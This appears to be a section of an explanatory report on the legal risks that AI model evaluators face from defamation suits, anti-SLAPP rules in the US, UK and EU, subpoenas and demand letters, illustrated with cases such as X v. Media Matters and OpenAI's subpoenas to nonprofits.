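A developer can bring a defamation claim alone in federal court only if the two sides are citizens of different states. A company is a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its main office. If the nonprofit is in Oakland and the developer is in San Francisco, a defamation claim alone has to go to state court, where California's statute applies in full. The developer could get into federal court by adding a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) claim over the nonprofit's jailbreak prompts.

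The nonprofit could also accidentally give up its protection by moving the case from state to federal court. A defendant from another state can often do this, and some lawyers do it by habit. An evaluator should first check whether it would lose the right to file an anti-SLAPP motion, appeal a denial immediately or recover its legal fees.

### X Corp. v. Media Matters

In November 2023, the watchdog group Media Matters reported that advertisements for major companies were appearing on X next to pro-Nazi posts. Elon Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", as ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts. X sued within days for business disparagement and interference. It filed in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, although X was then based in San Francisco and Media Matters in Washington, DC.

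X's complaint resembles a developer's objection to red teaming. X alleged that Media Matters had used a test account that followed only extremist accounts and large brands, then refreshed the page until the brands' advertisements appeared beside extremist posts. X did not deny that the account had seen the advertisements. By X's count, the account had seen 13 to 15 times as many advertisements per hour as an ordinary user. X argued that the article hid this and misled readers about how common the problem was.

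Because of *Klocke*, Media Matters could not use Texas's anti-SLAPP statute in that court. It filed an ordinary motion to dismiss instead, which Judge Reed O'Connor denied in August 2024. He also accepted that X could sue in Texas, partly because some of the advertisers were based there. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024), which strongly criticizes both X and O'Connor, argued that the decision was a victory for Musk whatever happened later.

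The case then turned into a long dispute over documents. In October 2024, the Fifth Circuit temporarily blocked an order requiring Media Matters to hand over information about its donors. In July 2025, it told O'Connor to reconsider Media Matters' request to move the case to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid* (2025). But the case was still in Texas in April 2026, when a judge ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process, according to Brewer's *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* (2026).

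In a California state court, Media Matters could have stopped most discovery by filing an anti-SLAPP motion. To defeat the motion, X would have needed evidence of falsity and actual malice. X might have produced enough, since the way Media Matters set up the account was a legitimate issue. But Media Matters could have appealed immediately if the court denied the motion, with the case on hold during the appeal, and winning would have entitled it to attorney's fees. Instead, Media Matters was still handing over documents two and a half years after X sued.

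Texas's anti-SLAPP statute still applies in the state's courts, so suing in Texas does not always remove anti-SLAPP protection. An evaluator who has accepted terms that send disputes to Texas, such as SpaceXSI's, therefore has reason to think carefully before moving a case from Texas state court to federal court.

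## Defamation and anti-SLAPP law outside the United States

A developer can sue a Californian evaluator in London or Sydney, because courts in many countries treat an online report as published wherever someone reads it. An evaluator with no money or staff abroad can usually block enforcement of a foreign defamation judgment against its assets in the United States. Evaluators who live in Britain, Canada or the European Union have to rely on local law, and English law is particularly hard on publishers because they have to prove that a damaging statement is true.

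### Foreign judgments and the SPEECH Act

In *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002), an Australian businessman sued the American publisher Dow Jones in the state of Victoria over an article on its website. The company argued that it had published the article in New Jersey, where it kept its servers. The High Court of Australia let the case continue in Victoria because people there had downloaded the article.

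English courts must now decline a defamation case against a publisher who neither lives nor is based in the UK, unless England is clearly the most appropriate place to sue. A lawsuit over a report with 50,000 American readers and 2,000 English ones would probably fail that test, unless most of the damage to the developer's reputation happened in England.

The SPEECH Act of 2010 limits a developer's ability to enforce a foreign defamation judgment in the United States. Congress passed it after a London case against Rachel Ehrenfeld, a New York author whose book on terrorist financing had sold 23 copies in England. A US court may enforce such a judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as US law does, or if the publisher would also have lost under US law. The foreign court must also have had a fair basis for jurisdiction over the publisher. The party seeking enforcement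 has to prove all this, and usually pays the publisher's legal fees if it fails.

In 2013 a federal appeals court applied the Act and refused to enforce a Canadian judgment against a blogger in Mississippi. The owners of a hotel in Nova Scotia had won about C$427,000 from him in a Canadian court, where he had not defended the case. The appeals court refused because Canadian law gave him less protection than US law, and the owners had not shown that a Mississippi court would have ruled for them.

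The Act does not stop the foreign lawsuit, and it does not protect a bank account in London or a staff member who lives there. It covers only defamation and similar claims, so it probably does not apply to a foreign judgment for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

### Loss, truth and opinion in England

The Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to its reputation. For a business, this means serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v. Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that judges must consider a statement's actual effects as well as how bad the words sound. A developer with billions in revenue would struggle to show that losing one $600,000 contract was serious, but a startup with ten customers might succeed. The financial test does not apply to individuals, so a chief executive named in an evaluator's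 report could sue without proving any lost sales.

A company that passes this test does not have to prove, as it generally would in the US, that the statement was false or that the evaluator was at fault. Instead, the evaluator has to prove a defence, such as that the statement was substantially true. If nobody can repeat the evaluation, the doubt counts against the evaluator, so a complete log is even more valuable in England.

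The Act also protects honest opinion. The statement must be recognisable as opinion and indicate its basis, at least in general terms. An honest person must have been able to hold the opinion based on a fact that existed at the time of publication. The defence fails if the publisher did not hold the opinion.

A High Court ruling from March 2026, *Setu Kamal v Tax Policy Associates Ltd & Anor* (Collins Rice, 2026), shows how generous this defence can be. Tax Policy Associates, a not-for-profit founded by the lawyer Dan Neidle, had published a critical report on a tax scheme and on Setu Kamal, a barrister whom the scheme's promoters described as their adviser. Kamal sued for libel and for malicious falsehood, the English counterpart of trade libel. The judge ruled for the defendants without a trial, noting that an honest person can hold an opinion that is unfair, exaggerated or even stupid.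 The report explained its opinions, and court judgments and other public records supported them. The defendants could also rely on facts that the report had left out.

Courts can take years to decide whether a statement is opinion. In 2008 the science writer Simon Singh wrote that the British Chiropractic Association "happily promotes bogus treatments", and the association sued him. A judge read the words as an accusation of deliberate dishonesty, which Singh would have had to prove. In 2010 the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling and treated them as Singh's opinion of the medical evidence, and the association dropped its suit. An English judge would face much the same question if an evaluator wrote that an AI developer had "misled the public".

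### Publication on a matter of public interest

An evaluator that gets a fact wrong may still have a defence. According to Hamlins' *A decade of the Defamation Act 2013*, the statement must concern a matter of public interest, and the publisher must have reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. The safety of a widely used chatbot should easily satisfy the first requirement. For the second, a judge would look at how the evaluator checked its results and whether it asked the developer for comment, while allowing for editorial judgement.

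The public interest defence can expire while a report is still online. The businessman Arron Banks sued the journalist Carole Cadwalladr over remarks in a TED talk. The defence protected her at first, but the judge held that it lapsed in April 2020, after the authorities announced that they had found no evidence that Banks broke the law. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held her liable for the talk's continued publication after that date, and Banks received £35,000 in damages. An evaluator that gets solid proof of an error should therefore correct the online report quickly, even if it had good reasons to publish the original.

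### Peer review, preprints and blog posts

English law gives statements in peer-reviewed journals a privilege against defamation claims, which a claimant can defeat only by proving malice. According to the official notes to the *Defamation Act 2013*, the statement must relate to a scientific or academic matter, and the journal's editor and at least one other expert must have carried out an independent review of its merit before publication.

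CMS's *Defamation update part two*, a law firm's account of the first High Court ruling on this privilege, advises journals to keep their review process clear, fair and free from conflicts of interest. It adds that other publications can claim the privilege for fair and accurate copies or summaries of a reviewed article.

Much AI research reaches readers in other ways:

- **Preprints** do not qualify, because they appear before a journal has reviewed them. If a journal later accepts the paper, the authors should replace the preprint with the accepted version. An old preprint may still contain a claim that the reviewers made them remove.
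- **Conference papers** are uncertain. Experts review them, but the Act refers only to journals, and many leading AI papers appear in conference proceedings.
- **Blog posts** can use that protection for copies and summaries, but a new accusation in the post gets none from the article.
- **An evaluator's own reports** do not qualify, even if outside experts checked them. The checking would still help to show that the evaluator reasonably believed publication was in the public interest.

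The honest opinion defence lets a writer base an opinion on facts stated in an earlier peer-reviewed article, so a blogger can cite the failure rate reported in the article and then give a harsh opinion of the product.

### The UK's anti-SLAPP rules

The *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2023) introduced England's first anti-SLAPP rules, which came fully into force in June 2025. They apply only if the publication concerns economic crime, such as fraud, and the publisher's purpose relates to the public interest in fighting it. The claimant must also have intended to cause the publisher harassment, expense or other inconvenience beyond that of ordinary litigation. A court can then strike out the claim unless the claimant shows that it would probably succeed at trial. The publisher does not have to pay the claimant's legal costs unless the publisher's own misconduct justifies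 it.

Kamal's suit was the first in which the High Court considered these rules. The judge, Collins Rice, found that he had intended to cause excessive inconvenience by seeking an urgent injunction without telling the defendants, putting an £8 million value on a claim that his documents did not support, and trying to get details of the organisation's sources and subscribers. The judge declared the claim a SLAPP and would have struck it out on that ground if it had not already failed on others.

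The defence cost £146,644, according to Neidle (2026), who recovered the full amount but called that very unusual. *SLAPPs* (2026), a commentary on the media law blog Inforrm, attributes much of the cost to the anti-SLAPP rules. The judge took 117 paragraphs to apply them, compared with 59 to decide the case on ordinary grounds.

Most criticism of AI models falls outside the current rules. A developer does not commit an economic crime merely by releasing a chatbot that gives harmful answers. An evaluator would have a better argument that the rules apply if it had reason to suspect that the developer had defrauded customers with knowingly false safety claims, and believed that publishing would help an investigation. But a report that suggests fraud is much harder to defend as true.

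Wider reform had not passed by early December 2026. The International Bar Association's *Freedom of expression* reports that an earlier bill failed when the parliamentary session ended in 2024, and that members introduced two new bills in June 2026. One of them, sponsored by Sir John Whittingdale, passed its second reading in the House of Commons unopposed on November 27. The government backs it, according to the Ministry of Justice's *New protections will stop powerful figures silencing scrutiny* (2026).

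The UK Parliament's *Strategic Litigation Against Public Participation (No. 2) Bill* would extend the rules in England and Wales to statements on any matter of public interest, including AI evaluations. Before striking out a claim, a judge would also have to decide that the public interest favoured doing so. The bill keeps a requirement that the claimant's behaviour suggest an intention to cause unusual harm. Inforrm argues that a rich claimant can make a defendant's life unbearable while following every rule of procedure. The requirement is a serious weakness for evaluators, since a large developer can hire lawyers who would avoid Kamal's mistakes. A rival bill from Baroness Stowell in the House of Lords has no such requirement.

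### The EU's anti-SLAPP directive

Directive 2024/1069 requires EU countries to protect people and organisations sued for taking part in public debate. It applies only to civil cases with a cross-border element. A case has no cross-border element if both sides are based in the court's country and everything else relevant to the dispute is there too. If OpenAI sued a French nonprofit in Paris, the directive would apply. If the French developer Mistral sued the same nonprofit there, the nonprofit would have to show that something relevant to the dispute was outside France, such as readers in Belgium.

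The directive gives the defendant several protections:

- **Early dismissal.** The court can dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim at an early stage, and the claimant has to substantiate its case when the defendant asks for this.
- **Security.** The court can make the claimant set money aside for the defendant's costs, and possibly for damages.
- **Costs.** A claimant who brings abusive proceedings can have to pay all the defendant's reasonable legal costs, even in countries that normally allow only a fixed sum.
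- **Penalties.** Courts must be able to impose fines or equally effective measures on abusive claimants.
- **Foreign judgments.** Courts must refuse to recognise a judgment from outside the EU if they would consider the claim manifestly unfounded or abusive under their own law. A defendant based in the EU can also claim compensation at home for an abusive lawsuit abroad.

"Manifestly unfounded" is a demanding standard, so a claim with some factual support could survive it. Borg-Barthet and Farrington, in *The EU's Anti-SLAPP Directive*, call the law a major step forward but urge countries to adopt stronger protections than it requires.

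Countries had until May 7, 2026, to transpose the directive (put it into national law). The table combines the survey in *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) with later developments.

| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Final measures in place by the deadline | Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Law passed within five weeks | Belgium, Croatia |
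| Still completing the process in May, but not on the Commission's July list | Estonia, Finland, Poland |
| On the Commission's July list for incomplete transposition | Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain |
| Not bound by the directive | Denmark |

Belgium's law implementing the EU's Anti-SLAPP Directive took effect on June 22 (Kruger, 2026, *SLAPP-Directive implemented in Belgium*). Croatia's parliament passed its anti-SLAPP law on June 10, though the opposition warned that claimants would turn to criminal proceedings instead (Delač, 2026, *Izglasan zakon protiv SLAPP tužbi*). In July, the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against 14 countries over their transposition of the directive and gave them two months to respond (EAPIL, 2026, *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings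 Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition*).

Italy's government has issued a decree to implement the EU's anti-SLAPP directive, but campaigners say it leaves nine in ten cases unprotected, according to OBCT's *SLAPP, il Governo recepisce la direttiva contro le azioni legali temerarie*. Austria still had only a draft on November 30. Komarova's *Austria* (2026) includes a letter from press freedom groups that welcomes the draft because it also covers domestic cases.

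An evaluator needs to read the national law as well as the directive. The Dutch government's bill, for instance, changes only the provision on security for costs. In November 2026, Borg-Barthet told the European Parliament that several countries had done only the minimum, according to *Aberdeen academic addresses European Parliament on anti-SLAPP protections* in Scottish Legal News.

### Proctorio v. Linkletter

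A Canadian case shows that even a broad anti-SLAPP law can fail to end a lawsuit quickly. Proctorio, an American company, sells software that monitors students through their webcams during online exams and flags behaviour as suspicious. Ian Linkletter, a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia, thought the software harmed students. In August 2020 he criticised it on Twitter and linked to Proctorio's YouTube videos that showed instructors how its features worked.

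The videos were "unlisted", so YouTube's search did not show them, but anyone with a link could watch. Linkletter also posted a screenshot from the company's help centre and another showing its course material. Proctorio sued him in British Columbia within weeks for copyright infringement and breach of confidence. It did not sue for defamation, so the accuracy of his criticism was not the central issue. Slashdot's *Proctorio Settles Curious Lawsuit With Librarian Who Shared Public YouTube Videos* quotes an Ars Technica report that Proctorio got a temporary injunction by wrongly describing the videos as private. The court granted the injunction before hearing from Linkletter.

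Linkletter applied to dismiss the suit under British Columbia's Protection of Public Participation Act. The defendant must first show that the case arises from expression on a matter of public interest. The claimant must then show grounds to believe that its claim has substantial merit and the defendant has no valid defence. The claimant must also show that the harm it suffered is serious enough to outweigh the public interest in protecting the expression.

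The anti-SLAPP application mostly failed. In March 2022 the judge accepted that Linkletter had spoken on a matter of public interest and narrowed the injunction, but let the lawsuit continue. Linkletter appealed, and the province's Court of Appeal ruled against him in April 2023, by which time the anti-SLAPP dispute had taken years.

The two sides settled before trial in late 2025, five years after Proctorio sued, so no court made a final decision on whether sharing the links broke the law. An evaluator can reduce this risk by describing what a developer's training material contains, quoting only what is necessary, and checking whether the public can find the material without a login or special link. These steps would not have prevented every claim against Linkletter, but they would have given Proctorio fewer grounds for complaint.

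### The invented report in London and Brussels

If the three-person nonprofit were in London, the developer would first have to prove that the report caused it serious financial loss. The nonprofit could defend the count of 78 harmful answers as true by producing its log, and the failing grade as honest opinion. The report's phrase "misled the public" would be the main danger. If a judge read it as an accusation of deliberate lying, the nonprofit would have no proof and would need the public interest defence. That defence would be hard to establish if the nonprofit had never asked the developer about the 95% claim. The current anti-SLAPP rules probably would not help.

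If the nonprofit were in Brussels and the developer in California, Belgium's new law should apply because the dispute crosses a border. The nonprofit could ask for early dismissal, with a good chance of success on the claims about the count and the grade but, as in California, a weaker one on the claim about "misled the public". If the developer instead sued and won in the United States, it might need a Belgian court to enforce the judgment. The nonprofit could then argue that the claim was abusive, but a judge would be unlikely to agree if the developer had shown that the accusation was false.

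## Subpoenas, legal threats and their effect on research

No AI developer is widely known to have sued an independent evaluator over published test results. A web search and a news search in early December 2026, using phrases such as "AI company sues researchers over published evaluation of its model", found no such case. Two searches are too few to rule one out and would easily miss a suit that settled quietly or went to private arbitration.

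Companies have also put pressure on critics without first having to convince a court that the critics had done anything wrong. Tesla demanded that a campaign group take down driving tests it had published, Midjourney banned an artist who published images that were awkward for the company, and OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that opposed its restructuring.

### Suits, demand letters and account bans

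Whether an AI developer has sued a critic depends on what counts as an AI developer. ShotSpotter and Proctorio, which sell software that automatically flags sounds or behaviour, both sued critics who had not tested their products. ShotSpotter sued VICE over its reporting on court files, and Proctorio sued Ian Linkletter for sharing links to its training videos. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Media Matters over studies of its social network rather than its chatbot. MeetingTV's suit against Koi Security does concern technical findings, but Koi, the defendant, is the company with the AI product. According to Axios, the case raises a wider question about how far researchers are responsible for the impact of their findings.

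| Action | Company and target | What the target had published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | ShotSpotter against VICE | An article based on court files | Dismissed in 2022 |
| Lawsuit | Proctorio against Ian Linkletter | Criticism, with links to training videos | Settled in 2025 |
| Demand letter | Tesla to the Dawn Project | Videos of driving tests | The group kept its video up |
| Account ban | Midjourney against Reid Southen | Near copies of film stills | He lost two accounts |
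| Subpoena | OpenAI to at least seven nonprofits | Criticism of its restructuring | At least one avoided handing over everything |

Account suspensions are probably the most common of these risks for people who test models. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases at four companies by early 2024. That September, OpenAI emailed warnings to users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, and threatened to cut off their access. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who managed generative AI bug bounties at Mozilla, complained that the warning hindered his safety research. Companies generally do not publish how many researchers they suspend, so the frequency is unknown.

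Demand letters are even harder to count, because recipients who give in have little reason to tell anyone. Those who refuse may publish the letter to embarrass the company.

### Tesla's letter to the Dawn Project

In August 2022 the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released a video of a Tesla hitting child-sized mannequins on a test track. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, wrote on Twitter that the cars "will indiscriminately mow down children" and announced a national television campaign.

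Two days later, in Tesla's *Cease and Desist* (2022), a company lawyer accused O'Dowd and his group of spreading defamatory information and "disparaging Tesla's commercial interests", the language of trade libel. Tesla gave them 24 hours to retract. It also told them to remove the videos, disclose who had paid for the tests, name any regulator that had endorsed their method, and preserve every document, video and message about the tests.

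An evaluator can usually refuse to answer a company's questions about funding, because the company has no general right to a critic's funding records outside a lawsuit. A deadline in the company's letter also has no legal force in itself. However, a recipient who expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant documents, whether or not the letter asks for it.

Tesla and the Dawn Project disagreed about whether FSD had been on. Tesla relied on a report by the car website Electrek that it was not. According to Fortune (2022), the argument was that FSD needs map data and the test took place on a closed course. The Dawn Project gave Electrek a sworn statement that FSD was active "in the manner instructed by the owner's manual". Continuous footage of the car's display would have been better evidence than either. Tesla also cited tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which two of its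 models avoided child dummies. By Tesla's own description, those tests rated automatic emergency braking, so they provide little evidence about how FSD drives.

O'Dowd owned a software company that supplied the car industry, and he had just lost a US Senate race in which he campaigned only on Tesla's software. Electrek's *Tesla sends cease and desist to billionaire running smear campaign* (2022) says he spent several million dollars on advertisements against the software. These interests don't make the test wrong, but they would have let Tesla argue that the advertisements were commercial promotion under the Lanham Act.

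O'Dowd refused to take the video down, and Tesla does not appear to have sued. The group later showed more of its tests in an advertisement during the 2023 Super Bowl. O'Dowd, a self-described billionaire, can ignore a letter like Tesla's much more easily than the hypothetical three-person nonprofit could.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

A subpoena is a court-backed demand for documents or testimony. A company involved in a lawsuit can subpoena people outside the case who may have relevant evidence. OpenAI could do this in 2025 because Elon Musk was suing to stop its conversion to a for-profit company.

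*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas from OpenAI. One was the Future of Life Institute, which grades OpenAI in its AI Safety Index. OpenAI also subpoenaed the institute's president, Max Tegmark, personally. In the subpoenas, OpenAI requested information about funding, lobbying and its own corporate structure, but not about anyone's tests of its models.

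Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which had helped publish a 50-page report on OpenAI's history and organised an open letter about the company's restructuring. OpenAI sent Johnston and the organisation a 15-page subpoena each. It asked for every source of the group's funding, with dates and amounts, and for all its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. The Decoder reports that this included communications with journalists and lawmakers. Johnston said he would not have minded a question about Musk, but pointed out that his group had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. Some of the report's material came from confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, so full compliance could have exposed them.

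Encode, a three-person policy group, had worked on SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. A sheriff's deputy served its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home during dinner. OpenAI asked for Encode's documents about SB 53 and its "potential impact on OpenAI". In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said he kept quiet about the subpoena until the governor had signed the bill because he did not want to distract from the bill.

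OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company was defending itself against Musk, who he said was trying to damage it for his own benefit. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing OpenAI's restructuring, and Kwon said the other groups also seemed to oppose it and could in theory have had Musk's backing. He added that using a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how it fitted with other standards. Ann O'Leary, one of the company's lawyers, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

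Asking whether Musk had paid a group that filed a brief in his case seems reasonable, but Kwon's explanation is much less convincing for requests about every other donor or about a state bill. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see the relevance of even the Musk question for most of these groups, because the suspected links were so speculative. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

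In August 2025 a judge who had earlier allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's takeover efforts said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. By October, Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted. It is unclear how much the other groups handed over.

An anti-SLAPP motion would not have helped the recipients of OpenAI's subpoenas, because it is a request to dismiss a claim and OpenAI had not made one against them. A recipient in a federal case can instead object in writing, generally within 14 days. The company then has to narrow its request or ask a judge to enforce it. Evaluators rarely have to accept the first version of a subpoena, though they should have a lawyer write the objection. Keeping confidential sources' names out of shared folders and ordinary email would limit what a search turns up.

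### The FTC and NewsGuard

Governments can also demand an evaluator's records. NewsGuard, best known for rating news sites, also tests chatbots. In August 2025 it reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Its dispute with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is about the news ratings, which some advertisers use to decide where to advertise.

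In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who soon became the FTC's chair, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" that censored conservative media. The following May the FTC sent the company a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena but does not require a lawsuit. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages and took part in at least ten meetings, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. When the agency still wanted more, NewsGuard asked it to withdraw the demand. Its *Petition to Quash the United States Federal Trade Commission’s Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) argues that the investigation was retaliation for the company's journalism.

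NewsGuard sued in February 2026 with help from FIRE, a free speech group. NewsGuard also challenged a condition that the FTC had placed on the merger of Omnicom and Interpublic, both large advertising companies. The condition effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings.

The FTC denied that it was retaliating and refused to withdraw its demand for nearly every record NewsGuard had made or received since 2018. It said the demand was part of an investigation into advertising boycotts. The investigation has some legal basis, since competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing to a boycott, but it should not require so many records. A judge called the FTC's boycott subpoenas "exceedingly broad" in March, according to Law360's *NEWSGUARD TECHNOLOGIES v. FEDERAL TRADE COMMISSION et al* (2026).

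The FTC dropped the demand in April, saying that a settlement with three other advertising companies meant it no longer needed the records. R Street's *A First Amendment Win*, a commentary sympathetic to NewsGuard, celebrated the decision. NewsGuard did not, because it could lose more customers under the settlement, which stops those three companies from steering advertisers' money according to journalistic standards unless the advertisers explicitly ask.

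Judge Dabney Friedrich then denied NewsGuard's request for a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that at a hearing on October 6, 2026, the appeals judges also pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm it had suffered. The appeals court does not seem to have ruled by early December, so Friedrich's order stands. The order does not settle whether the FTC acted lawfully, and NewsGuard may ask for an injunction again.

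Media Matters had more success against a similar FTC demand. Another judge blocked it in August 2025, finding that the investigation probably violated the First Amendment, and an appeals panel voted two to one that October to keep the block in place, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*. The panel stressed that the facts were unusual and, so far, undisputed. An AI evaluator that sells ratings is more exposed to this kind of pressure than one that relies on donations, because a regulator can impose conditions on the companies that buy the ratings.

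### Evidence that legal fear deters research

Direct evidence of a chilling effect on AI evaluators is weak. Longpre et al. based their account on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and acknowledged that this sample was skewed. People who join a campaign for legal protection are more likely than others to have had trouble. Nobody gave the Register of Copyrights a specific example of section 1201 holding researchers back, so she was unconvinced that it was doing so.

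In 2016 a working group convened by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, surveyed more than 400 researchers in the related field of security. About 60% said the threat of legal action was a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. This figure concerns what researchers do after finding a flaw. Someone who fears a company's lawyers might still do the research and then publish it anonymously or tell nobody.

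The closest parallel is a September 2023 survey of 167 social media researchers by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which Reuters reported that November. Respondents described 30 cancelled projects about X, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Most feared that X would sue over their findings or their use of data. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate only weeks before the survey, which helps explain the fear. But X had also ended free access to its data that year, which would have stopped many of these projects even without any legal threat. Participation was voluntary, and researchers with a cancelled project had more reason to respond.

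These surveys make it very likely that legal fear changes what some researchers do, but they do not measure how many AI evaluations are missing as a result. That number would be hard to find. Wikipedia counts its page views, so Jonathon Penney could show in a 2016 study that visits to articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the revelations about US surveillance. There is no similar count of tests that researchers considered and dropped. A researcher may also choose an open-weight model for several reasons at once, such as cost, convenience and the terms of service, and may not know which mattered most.

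Much of the effect may also be on how reports are worded. On a lawyer's advice, the invented nonprofit might delete "misled the public", an accusation its tests could not support, or the developer's name, which buyers most needed to know. Researchers who ask evaluators only whether fear of a lawsuit changed a report would count both deletions as chilling effects. Law school clinics and university research offices could produce better evidence by keeping anonymous records of which projects people abandon after asking for legal advice, and why.

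### Why few lawsuits could mean two different things

Evaluators may worry too much about being sued. Developers may not want to sue, because a suit over accurate results would probably fail and would bring the report to far more readers.

An absence of lawsuits could also mean that evaluators avoided the findings most likely to provoke one. Suppose evaluators have published 300 critical reports and no developer has sued. Even if the reports were all equally risky, the chance of a suit could still be as high as about 1% per report, at the usual 95% confidence level. A nonprofit could reasonably fear a 1% chance of a $500,000 legal defence it could not pay for. The published reports are also very weak evidence about the risk of reports that evaluators were too afraid to publish.

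Developers may also have less need to sue over a report when they can edit or block it before publication. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Two days after that article, Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR, in which Anthropic gave up its veto but kept a broad right to redact.

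The low number of lawsuits is decent evidence that a careful report based on public access to a model will not end in court. The risk is harder to judge for a report that accuses a developer of lying or relies on leaked documents, because hardly anyone has published one.

### Insurance, defence funds and free lawyers

An evaluator can prepare for the cost of a dispute in several ways, but each leaves gaps. The table shows the usual terms, which vary.

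| Source of help | Usually pays for | Common gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Media liability insurance | Lawyers, settlements and damages in suits over published content | Disputes that began before the policy, statements the publisher knew were false, and often breach of contract |
| Legal defence fund | Some or all of the lawyers' fees | Damages, and people outside the fund's field |
| Free lawyer or law school clinic | The lawyers' time | Damages, expert witnesses and sometimes a full trial |
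| University indemnity | Lawyers and damages for work done as part of the job | Private projects, deliberate wrongdoing and often students |

Media liability insurance is the only one of these protections that a small nonprofit can buy. It typically covers defamation, product disparagement and copyright claims, after the evaluator has paid a deductible. In many policies, legal fees count towards the maximum payout, so a nonprofit that has $1 million of cover and spends $600,000 on its defence has only $400,000 left for a settlement. If a policy excludes knowing falsehoods and a developer alleges actual malice, many insurers keep paying for the defence until a court finds actual malice.

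The larger gap is that an insurance policy written for publishers may not cover claims that the evaluator broke the terms of service or violated the CFAA, because those claims are about testing. The nonprofit should describe its red teaming to the insurer and ask for written confirmation that the policy covers it. It should also ask whether the policy covers subpoenas, since some policies do so only as an optional extra.

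An evaluator that wants legal insurance has to buy it before a dispute starts. Johnston looked for coverage after receiving OpenAI's subpoenas, and every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the fight between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. That is one person's experience, but insurers routinely refuse to cover disputes they can already foresee.

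Defence funds can help people without insurance. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, set up in the United States in 2023, helps good-faith security researchers pay for lawyers when they face legal threats. Like the Justice Department's charging policy, it may not extend to someone testing for bias. Crowdfunding is not limited to security research, but it depends on publicity. Newspapers covered the Data Colada case heavily, and an unknown evaluator could not count on raising nearly as much as those bloggers did.

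Free legal help has mattered in several of these disputes. Calvin estimates that it saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Large law firms also take such cases, but many already work for AI companies and would have a conflict of interest. Law school clinics are often most useful early on, for reviewing a draft report or answering a demand letter. They have limited staff, and some serve only particular groups. A Boston University clinic, for example, advises students there and at MIT.

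A university normally defends employees sued over their research, but it may decide that a personal blog or a paid consulting project was not part of the job. It also usually chooses the lawyers and can settle over the researcher's objections. An academic evaluator should get written confirmation that the project counts as university work, and ask whether the university would also defend any students who run the tests. If researchers sign a developer's access agreement without the university's approval, the university may have grounds to refuse to defend them.
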